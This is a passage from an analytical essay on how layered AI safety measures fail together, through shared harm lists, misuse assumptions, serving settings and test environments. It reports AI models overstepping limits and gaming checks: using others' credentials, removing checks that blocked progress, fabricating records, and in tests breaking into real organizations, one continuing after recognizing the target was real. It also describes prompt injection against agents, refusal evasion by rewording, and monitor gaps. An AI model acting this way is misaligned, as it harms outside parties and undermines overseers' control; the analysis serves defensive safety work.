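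OpenAI also uses auditing agents, AI systems with a large computing budget that search for misbehavior instead of running a fixed list of tests. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. An auditor that changes its approach is harder to prepare for than a fixed list. But if it is built from the same model it audits, or uses the same grader as the other tests, it may overlook the same things.

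## Shared harm definitions and threat assumptions

A developer's separate questions, graders and auditors may all check for the same harms. Before anyone collects training data or writes a test, someone has to decide what counts as harmful. The result is usually a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as violent crime or weapons. Layers built from this list don't check for harms that aren't on it. They may also share unwritten assumptions about how misuse happens, for example that an attack takes place in a single conversation.

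### One list in every layer

Guard models show most clearly how a layer depends on the list. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write the verdict of a guard that screens images and text as

G(I, T) = (y, c)

where I is the image, T is the text, and y is either "safe" or "unsafe". If y is "unsafe", c is a category from a fixed taxonomy. A guard like this has no way to answer "harmful, but in none of these categories". It has to put the content in a category that doesn't quite fit or call it safe.

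Developers can use the same list for the other layers:

- For refusal training, they collect harmful requests in each category and train the model to decline them.
- For tests, they write questions in each category and count the harmful answers.
- For account monitoring, their software counts the guard's flags on each account.

Suppose the shared list of harms covers violence, weapons, fraud and hate speech, but not covert political campaigns, in which a client pays for posts made to look like they come from ordinary citizens. The training data then has no examples of refusing such work. The guard has no category for it, so it flags nothing for the account monitor to count. The tests have no questions about it, so the measured failure rate stays the same however many campaigns use the model. Reviewing labeled examples could reveal a mistake within a category, but not that a category is missing.

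If covert campaigns make up 5% of harmful requests, and the combined safeguards let through all of them and 1% of the rest, the true failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A developer whose tests leave out covert campaigns would measure 1%. Halving that measured rate would lower the true rate only to about 5.5%.

In the worst case, a harm left out of the shared definition gets past every safeguard. A model trained to refuse certain requests may also decline similar ones, and a guard may flag a new harm if one of its categories is broad enough. But the developer can't count on either, because nobody has tested for that harm.

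### A guard with no category for the attack

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, came across a clear case of a missing category. They combined nine public collections into a set of 43,523 prompts to test how well classifiers detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training). They then ran six published guards, without further training, on a random sample of the prompts, prompts from five of the collections, and a copy of the random sample with disguised spelling. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

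| Guard | Random sample | Five collections | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters (IBM) | 0.757 | 0.901 | 0.527 |
| DeBERTa prompt injection classifier (Protect AI) | 0.721 | 0.004 | 0.695 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion (Ai2) | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.628 |
| PromptGuard, 86 million (Meta) | 0.703 | 0.984 | 0.085 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion (Google) | 0.437 | 0.033 | 0.373 |
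| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion (Meta) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

High scores in the middle column mean little, because 97% of those prompts are harmful and a guard that flagged everything would score 0.985. PromptGuard flagged all 100 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3's score of 0.000 means it caught almost none of the harmful prompts in any test.

Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories of harmful content, and none of them is prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). According to Majhi and colleagues, most of the prompts they collected tell the model to ignore its rules or play a role, without mentioning anything harmful. The test labels these prompts as attacks, but they are safe under Llama Guard's categories, so the researchers call its score "a taxonomy mismatch, not a model failure".

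This explanation fits the random sample better than the five collections, which include JailbreakBench and similar sets. Those sets consist largely of direct requests for harmful help, which the 14 categories are meant to cover. In Young's tests, which also used requests from JailbreakBench, the same guard caught an estimated 59% of harmful prompts. Majhi and colleagues say the zero isn't an error in reading the guard's output. The missing category is unlikely to be the only reason for it, though, and the two studies may have given the guard its input in different ways.

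The practical danger depends on which other safeguards the developer uses with the guard. Meta offers PromptGuard for the attacks that Llama Guard 3 doesn't cover, but in these tests PromptGuard flagged 95% of the harmless prompts in the random sample. An output guard could also catch some harmful answers, because instructions for a weapon fall into one of the 14 categories even if the manipulated prompt that produced them didn't.

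An agent that acts through software tools has less protection. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling a shopping agent to buy from a different seller. Neither the text nor the purchase involves violence, weapons or hate speech, so content guards on the input and the output could both let the attack through. If the developer's refusal training and tests used the same 14 categories, they would miss it too.

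### A narrow definition of success

Safeguards in a stack can also share a definition of a successful attack. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's weapons safeguards, they counted an attack as high-risk only if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One advantage of this definition is that narrow rules cause few false refusals. The production system wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests. If a developer built 20 such systems for 20 kinds of harm, and no two wrongly refused the same request, together they would wrongly refuse 1%. That is more than double the 0.38% rate that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, limited the use of an earlier version.

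Setting the pass mark relative to an unprotected model also keeps poor answers from counting as successes. A vague or mistaken answer about weapons is much less dangerous than a detailed one, and getting around safeguards often makes a model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 49% and 32.3% when researchers used two methods of disguising requests and answers.

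The number of vulnerabilities found depends heavily on the cutoff:

| System | Attacks that worked on more than five questions | Attacks that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 0 |

An attack that got full answers to five questions would not appear in either column. Leaving it out makes sense if the main worry is someone who needs help with every stage of building a weapon, but less sense if it is someone with training who is stuck on one step.

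The pass mark also depends on how well the unprotected model scores. Suppose that model meets 20 of the grader's 50 criteria for a question, so an answer that meets 10 counts as harmful. If its successor meets 40, the mark rises to 20. An answer that meets 15 criteria then no longer counts as harmful, although it is just as useful to whoever receives it. Using a fixed standard alongside the relative one would catch such answers.

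Finally, the definition covers only these weapons. The red-team questions, the grading criteria and the rules that generate the classifiers' training data all have the same limit, so better results on them are not evidence of safety against fraud, surveillance or propaganda. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but a reader could easily mistake their finding that no red-teamer beat the system on all eight questions for evidence that the model is safe in general.

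### Five assumptions about misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases contradict several assumptions that often lie under more than one layer:

- **An attack takes place in one conversation.** Trained refusal and most classifiers judge a request by the conversation it appears in. A group of Chinese-speaking operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that a new conversation could resume a hacking campaign partway through. In some influence operations, actors reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.
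- **One account belongs to one actor.** Account monitoring and bans depend on this. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners and blended in with their traffic.
- **The adversary is a person.** Red-team programs often measure a system's strength in hours of human effort, which says less about an adversary that runs day and night. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. By 2026, the Chinese-speaking operators had 13 agents that collected documents on a schedule, without anyone directing them. People still chose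 the targets and reviewed the results in the cases Anthropic studied, so the assumption failed for routine work more than for major decisions.
- **Agents can't communicate with each other.** A monitor that reads each agent's record separately depends on this. In the same Chinese-speaking group, a lead agent divided hacking tasks among many others working in parallel, so a single agent's record might show only a small piece of the plan. In 2026, OpenAI's agents also communicated during a test that was supposed to keep them apart.
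- **Harm is visible in a single message.** Guards and graders usually work on this basis. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Adding a political slant to a news story is ordinary work for an editor. The deception was in the network of sites, which once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

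One operation can break several of these assumptions at once. The Chinese-speaking group saved its plans between conversations, ran agents without supervision and split work among them. A guard that reads one message, a refusal that depends on one conversation and a monitor that reads one agent's record could each work as designed and still miss the operation.

### Which layers missed it

Anthropic doesn't always say which safeguard failed, but some of the accounts make it fairly clear. Trained refusal stopped some requests but not the operations behind them. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some of the work, so the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude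 to score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

These refusals also show that a model can decline requests over harms that don't fit neatly into a category. But if a guard looks for the same warning signs that the model learned in refusal training, milder wording may get a request past both.

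In the Central African case, the layers behind the refusals failed as well. The operator was producing daily content for a radio station, and Anthropic first learned of the network from outside researchers, INPACT and the project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic rated the operation a four on its six-step scale of how far influence operations spread, higher than the French, Turkish and Bangladeshi operations, which it found itself.

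Anthropic also found the other influence operations whose discovery it describes here, including Russian and Iranian ones, through its own detections and investigations, so its monitoring does catch some misuse. The cases can't show how much the monitoring misses, because they include only operations that Anthropic eventually found, and the company chose them because they were notable, not typical. Most of the influence content drew little or no real engagement.

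Safeguard layers can also end up with the same blind spot when a company updates them based on the operations it has caught. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they coordinate AI systems than in technical skill, and it updated both its classifiers and its probes to detect the behavior it had identified. This probably improved both layers, but automated safeguards and investigators had found all 832 accounts. Any kind of misuse that both had missed would be absent from the sample, so the updates wouldn't be designed to detect it.

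### What the published policies cover

In their published safety policies, developers list the dangers they consider serious enough to require special tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. The table shows how many policies list each kind of threat, alongside figures from the March 2025 edition.

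| Threat | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous action | 6 | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | 2 |

Cohere, whose policy focuses on risks to its business customers, is the only company that doesn't list chemical or biological weapons. It does list malware, which the table doesn't include under cyberattacks.

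The policies agree much less on threats outside weapons, hacking and AI research. The number of policies that list persuasion stayed at two because OpenAI dropped it while Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation". Anthropic added cyber operations in the same period. These changes suggest that threats are often left off a list because companies disagree about them, not because nobody has thought of them.

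Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of misuse: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities). Only cyber operations and biological misuse appear in most of the twelve policies. Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies cover influence operations. None of the twelve names surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons or distillation, although Naver and xAI list misuse in general.

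Companies can still act on these harms even though the policies mostly concern catastrophic risks. Anthropic, for example, banned the accounts in its report, although its own policy names few of the seven areas. But protection is probably uneven, with the listed dangers getting the most thorough testing and the strongest classifiers. A long series of smaller harms, such as a surveillance system built over hundreds of ordinary coding sessions, may face only the general safeguards.

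Companies sometimes use the same category to mean different things. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that meaningfully help people with basic training, compared with the tools available in 2021. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's March edition compared the model with online resources from 2023. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to people with low to medium resources. All three thresholds focus on people who lack expertise or resources, so the companies may all overlook help to skilled teams, though Anthropic also has a higher threshold for state weapons programs.

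### Reasons to agree on a list

Policies are similar partly because of regulation and public commitments. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define risk levels by what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

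If every company tests for the same categories of harm, such as help with biological weapons, outsiders can also compare how well their safeguards work. Shi and colleagues similarly note that, for guards, a taxonomy with clear definitions allows consistent auditing across applications. If each company wrote its own list, it could choose categories on which its model did well.

Expert agreement is another reason. Companies have worked with biologists to write questions and compare models' answers with those of specialists. If experts at different companies independently judge biological weapons to be among the worst dangers, their agreement is evidence that such weapons belong on the list. It is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because experts brought in to study biological weapons have little reason to look for fraud.

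The agreement is also not fully independent. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a free template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the European code and partly on its own comparison of existing policies. METR says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but a company that fills it in will probably produce a policy much like the earlier ones. A later comparison would then show more agreement without any new judgment about the risks.

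Customers and regulators can't count on one company's safeguards to catch what another's miss if both companies left out the same harm. An outside tester who follows the common list won't discover the gap either. A developer can keep the common list for testing and comparison and still have some people work without it, for example by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations and describe anything troubling in their own words. The tip about the Central African network came from people following the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, not from anyone checking messages against a list of harms.

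## Shared serving systems, settings and updates

A safeguard only works if the service runs it, even if the developer has listed every harm, trained each layer on different data and tested it on new requests. In production, a few pieces of software determine which safeguards check a request, what instructions the model receives and what gets logged. A fault in one of them can disable several otherwise unrelated layers at once.

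### The path of a request

Companies rarely publish full diagrams of their services, but a request to a commercial chatbot usually goes through something like these steps:

1. The gateway, the program that receives all incoming traffic, takes the request and asks the identity system which account sent it.
2. The service looks up the rules for that account in a settings store. They determine which model answers, which classifiers run and at what thresholds.
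3. The service puts the system prompt in front of the user's message.
4. The input classifier, the protected model and the output classifier act in turn. Both classifiers may run in the same classifier service.
5. The service writes the exchange and its scores to logs for monitoring and human review.

An update pipeline delivers new versions of all these parts, including the settings and the system prompt.

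In May 2025, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring (checks made after the answer has been sent), rapid response and access controls among its protections against weapons-related misuse. Some of these probably depend on the same parts, though they look like separate layers.

| Shared part | Safeguards that depend on it | What a silent fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | All screening of traffic | Let requests on another route skip the checks |
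| Identity system | Account monitoring, bans, access limits | Record misuse under the wrong account |
| Settings store | Classifiers, thresholds, logging | Exempt some accounts from several layers |
| Classifier service | Input and output screening | Remove both verdicts |
| System prompt | Refusal instructions, trained refusal | Give every conversation the same bad instruction |
| Logs | Monitoring, human review, investigations | Leave no record of misuse |
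| Update pipeline | Every part it updates | Send one bad file to every server |

Even a small gap in coverage can outweigh the benefit of extra layers. Suppose trained refusal and three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, so together they miss 0.01%. If one wrong setting then exempts 1% of harmful requests from all three classifiers, the stack misses 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11%, eleven times as many as before. A fourth classifier under the same setting would only reduce this to 0.10%. If attackers found the exempt route and all used it, the stack would miss 10%.

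### Closed, open or wrong

A safeguard fails closed if it blocks everything it can't check, and fails open if it lets everything through. It can also keep running with wrong values, such as an outdated threshold. This failure is often the hardest to notice because the service still answers requests and the safeguard still produces verdicts.

Commercial services have strong reasons to fail open. Suppose a classifier goes down for an hour, during which a million requests arrive, 100 of them harmful. Failing closed would refuse 999,900 harmless requests. Failing open would let the 100 harmful ones reach the model, and if its trained refusal misses 10% of harmful requests, it would stop about 90 of them. Customers would notice the refusals immediately, while the developer might never learn of the ten or so harmful answers. The case for failing open is weaker if one answer could contribute to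 a catastrophe, so a developer might reasonably fail closed for weapons and open for spam.

The pressure to keep answering also affects safeguards that are working. On a support page, Anthropic suggests that business customers write software that detects requests blocked by Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters and automatically retries them on Sonnet 4, which "uses different safety measures". Sonnet 4 is an older model, so its answers are probably less dangerous, but following the advice makes a request's safeguards depend on which model the customer's software sends it to.

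A service can also fall back openly on a weaker model. it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that, after a policy change in June 2026, Claude's web interface notifies users when it moves a restricted request from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. Customers whose software calls the model directly get an error message instead. A service could use the same fallback when a classifier gives no verdict, but developers have published very little about what their services do in that case.

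### One bad file at Cloudflare

The most detailed public account of such a failure comes from Cloudflare, which carries and screens web traffic for other businesses. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for one of its machine learning models stopped much of its network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions.

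The model scores every web request by how likely it is to come from a bot, meaning an automated program, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. It reads a file that lists its features, the traits it considers. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots. The failure developed in four steps:

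1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could see some underlying tables in the database.
2. The query did not specify which database it wanted, so it began returning duplicate rows.
3. The duplicates took the file from about 60 features to more than 200, the maximum that the software accepted. (Prince also says the file doubled in size, which would not be enough to reach 200.)
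4. The software had no way to handle a file over the limit, and it failed.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each web request, to a new one. Both versions read the bad file. The new proxy crashed and returned error pages, while the old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. As a result, old-proxy customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

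The new proxy therefore failed closed, while the old one ran with a wrong value whose effect depended on each customer's rules. A harm classifier that returned zero for everything could instead fail open. If zero meant harmless, every request would pass and no error message would alert the developer.

At 13:05, engineers moved two affected services back to the old proxy, which reduced the damage a little. The fault remained because both proxies depended on the same file. At 14:30, the engineers restored most traffic by replacing that file with an earlier one.

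The outage also affected other safeguards. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before they can open a company's applications, failed closed, so most new logins failed but nobody got in without a check. People who were already logged in were unaffected. The email security product kept delivering messages but lost one source of information about senders, so it detected spam less accurately.

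An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers first saw errors, but finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. The team at first suspected an attack.

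The gradual database update didn't limit the damage because the files it produced still went to the whole network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies this instant release as the weakness behind both the November outage and one on 5 December, which stopped traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. New software had to pass several checks before it reached all customers, but changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds.

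Both outages began with updates to security systems. The first was to bot detection, and the second was to a tool the company was adjusting to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability. Security teams want such updates to spread quickly because attackers move quickly. AI developers have the same reason to rush out a new classifier threshold, so their safeguards could be especially exposed to this kind of failure.

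Cloudflare concluded that when bot detection failed, the proxy should have let traffic through with a "passable classification". That is a sensible default for a company whose main job is to keep websites available. Its May 2026 follow-up describes a more careful approach, in which systems first try to keep using the last settings known to work, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. Where that isn't possible, product teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed. An AI developer could do the same with classifier settings, although old settings wouldn't cover whatever the update was meant to fix.

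### Grok's instructions

System prompts can fail in a similar way, because a service may give a model the same instructions in millions of conversations. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice said that its chatbot, Grok, had posted offensive or bizarre replies on the social network X because of instructions that should not have reached the model.

According to xAI's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text required a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock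 team to catch incidents that its automated systems missed. IT-Online reports that xAI also said it would publish its prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had brought back deprecated instructions. These changed how Grok used other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours.

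xAI blamed the prompt and not the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*. If that is right, tests of the model under its intended prompt could not have predicted these replies. The model's training didn't prevent them either. The reported explanations leave open whether a separate classifier also checked the posts and missed them, or whether none was running.

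The measures promised in May were too weak to prevent the July incident. Reviewing edits to a prompt doesn't help if other code can add instructions to it, and publishing the prompt helps only if the published text includes everything the model receives. A monitoring team may also need hours to recognize a problem and get permission to shut the bot down.

Grok 4 had no surname, so when users later asked for one it searched the internet and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" posts from July. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's announcement that it had corrected this by adjusting the prompts. Prompts are easy both to fix and to break because one edit changes every conversation.

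All of this rests on xAI's own explanations. According to The Decoder, the company had also blamed a February 2025 incident on an unauthorized change, that time by a former OpenAI employee. Outsiders could see what Grok posted but could not confirm who changed the instructions or why the checks failed.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The Grok failures were public within hours, but Anthropic's most serious known gap in coverage lasted eleven months, and the company disclosed it in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not protect any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, and ended in April 2026.

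A setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers never received them. The setting was therefore a common cause of failure for immediate blocking and for the slower review that should have caught its mistakes. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, mostly in open-ended conversations.

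The vetting of contractors was weak for a different reason. Outside vendors did it, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking help with known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models. The models' trained refusals may still have stopped many harmful requests, but they were the only remaining safeguard that examined what contractors asked for.

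Anthropic could investigate because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had content that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

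This is good evidence that large-scale misuse didn't happen, but weaker evidence about individual cases, because one model chose which transcripts people read, and finding nothing in 30 transcripts is still compatible with around 35 bad ones among the 378. Sonnet 5 might also share blind spots with the other Claude models.

Anthropic's own risk assessment had also missed the gap. Its February 2026 risk report listed monitoring of its programming tool Claude Code, proposed code changes and security, but did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company raised its rating of the earlier risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this "a quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps exist.

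In April 2026, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a separate flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only found out through an outside tip.

### Exemptions on purpose

Developers need settings that turn safeguards off, because some users have legitimate reasons to work without them. Anthropic lets some users, such as organizations it has vetted by hand, use models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. A biosecurity laboratory might need this. But these settings also make it possible to exempt the wrong customer by mistake.

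Monitoring also varies with the kind of traffic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors its staff's use of Claude. One monitor covers 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents might take a consequential action. The rate is 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of using software tools. Anthropic does not monitor some non-coding uses at all, although it logs most of them.

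If a model misbehaves in ten exchanges, the 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, and the 0.2% sample has a 2% chance. A routing error that put coding agents in the wrong category could therefore remove most of the protection without turning any monitor off.

Anthropic says the system also "offers some simple ways to disable monitoring". Several of its models didn't mention these ways when Anthropic asked them to guess the system's most important weaknesses. That is mildly reassuring about those models, though a capable model might leave a useful weakness out of its answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published later in August, said the company had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

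### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a small share of traffic first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare releases new software to employees, then to free customers, then to everyone else. Each team has to define in advance what counts as failure, and the system automatically undoes the change if it detects a failure. After the two outages, Cloudflare extended this process to settings.

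The choice of measurements matters more for safeguards than for most software. A classifier that accidentally lets everything through causes no crashes or complaints and reduces refusals, so it might look like an improvement by the usual measurements, such as error rates and customer satisfaction. To catch this failure, a developer would also need to send known harmful requests through the new version and check that it still blocks them, preferably along every route that real traffic takes.

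AI developers stage some releases, as in the shadow-mode test of Anthropic's weapons probe. Anthropic also started its most capable internal model, known only as Model 2, in a limited deployment where controls were better, according to thezvi. These examples involve a new classifier and a new model. There is little public evidence that developers apply the same caution to prompts, thresholds and exemptions, the kinds of settings that failed at xAI and Anthropic.

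### Separate switches

Separate switches let a developer turn off one part of a service without affecting the rest. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that in July 2025, xAI froze Grok's public account on X while people could still chat with Grok privately. This stopped the public posts quickly, but it would have been a poor choice if the instructions behind those posts had also affected private chats.

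Blocking and logging also need separate switches. If Anthropic's internal setting had turned off only blocking, reviewers would still have received the flagged exchanges and might have found the gap within days.

Switches also have to work when other systems are down. During Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems kept staff from reaching tools they needed. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. An AI developer could have the same problem if its switch for shutting down a model depended on an identity system that had failed. Emergency access outside the normal path solves this, but it creates another way around the safeguards, so the developer has to guard it and record its use.

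### Alarms for missing signals

An alarm for missing signals alerts someone when an expected signal stops arriving, whereas most monitoring looks for signs of trouble, such as a flagged request. The simplest version compares two counts. If the gateway passed on a million requests and the classifier service returned 990,000 verdicts, 10,000 requests went through unchecked.

Anthropic's gap would probably have been easy to detect this way. The 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 marked as high risk average about 25 a week over the eleven months. They may have come in bursts, since red-teaming exercises do, but months without a single flag from 50,000 people would have been a strong warning. Sending a harmful test request through each platform every day would have revealed the gap sooner.

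thezvi argues that Anthropic should make it impossible to turn off a monitor without setting off a loud alarm. Whether developers have such alarms is mostly unknown. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosure, which Anthropic says it made partly to prompt others to check for similar gaps. The lack of other reports is weak evidence that other services are fully covered, since Anthropic itself would have reported no gap before April 2026.

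An alarm can also have the same gap it is meant to detect. An alarm that checked only the platforms on a list of known risks would have missed the contractor platforms, which Anthropic's February assessment left out. Counting requests where the models run, instead of where users connect, would include traffic from platforms that nobody had thought to list.

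## Shared test environments and outside evaluators

Counting requests where the models run would also include traffic that developers leave unprotected on purpose. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, testers give it simulated targets and switch off the classifiers that would normally block the attempt. If the classifiers stayed on, a failed attack could mean that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier stopped it. Developers need to know which, because they use the result to choose safeguards for release. Some tests also use a version of the model without refusal training.

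That leaves the isolation of the test environment as almost the only barrier. Isolation tends to fail for many runs at once, since one wrong network setting exposes every run in the same environment.

Testers don't have to switch off every safeguard. A classifier that blocks an attack changes what the test measures, but an alarm that alerts a person when a model contacts a machine outside the test barely affects the measurement. In the summer of 2026, three sets of incidents came to light in which testers had switched off the classifiers and had no such alarm.

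### One contractor and three competitors

Irregular is a startup in Tel Aviv that builds simulated networks for testing AI models' hacking skills. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in total. All six runs used Irregular's test environment, where the machines had live internet access although the prompt told the model that they had none. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open.

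| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered early on that this might be a real attack, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
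| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The models' safety training was a second barrier besides isolation, but the misunderstanding weakened both. It left the network open, and it left a false statement in the prompt that made real companies look like part of the exercise. A model that would refuse to attack a real company may attack one it believes is simulated. This explains Mythos 5's behavior better than that of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the systems were real.

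The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic began its review on July 23, so the fault went unnoticed for at least 12 to 16 weeks. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach two days earlier, and it found all three incidents in its existing transcripts within a day.

OpenAI and Meta reported the same fault. OpenAI says a misconfiguration at Irregular gave its models access to the public internet during tests that should have been offline. In one test, according to OpenAI's statement quoted by Willison (2026), a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs began with a similar coincidence, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been using the same exercise. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026). The Star's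 *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service.

Irregular's own investigation concluded that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all stem from one issue, Calcalist reports. Its published findings did not give the total number of incidents and, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, added nothing to the earlier disclosures. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer, so the three companies' disclosures may not show the full extent of the fault.

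The three companies train their models separately and compete with one another, but this didn't protect them because all three relied on the same contractor to isolate their test environments. Sharing a contractor may still have been reasonable. Suppose a company that builds its own test environment has an independent 10% chance each year of leaving it open, while a specialist serving all three has a 5% chance of leaving all of them open. Using the specialist lowers the average number of exposed companies per year from 0.3 to 0.15, but raises the chance that all three are exposed at once from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

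Changing suppliers would be hard. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites CNBC's description of Irregular as one of the few organizations, along with METR and Apollo Research, that can run advanced cyber tests on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident arose from tests that OpenAI ran in its own environment. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

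OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together account for most of the safeguards:

| Safeguard | State during the tests | What OpenAI says it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off, to measure full ability | Flagged the high-risk answers as unsafe |
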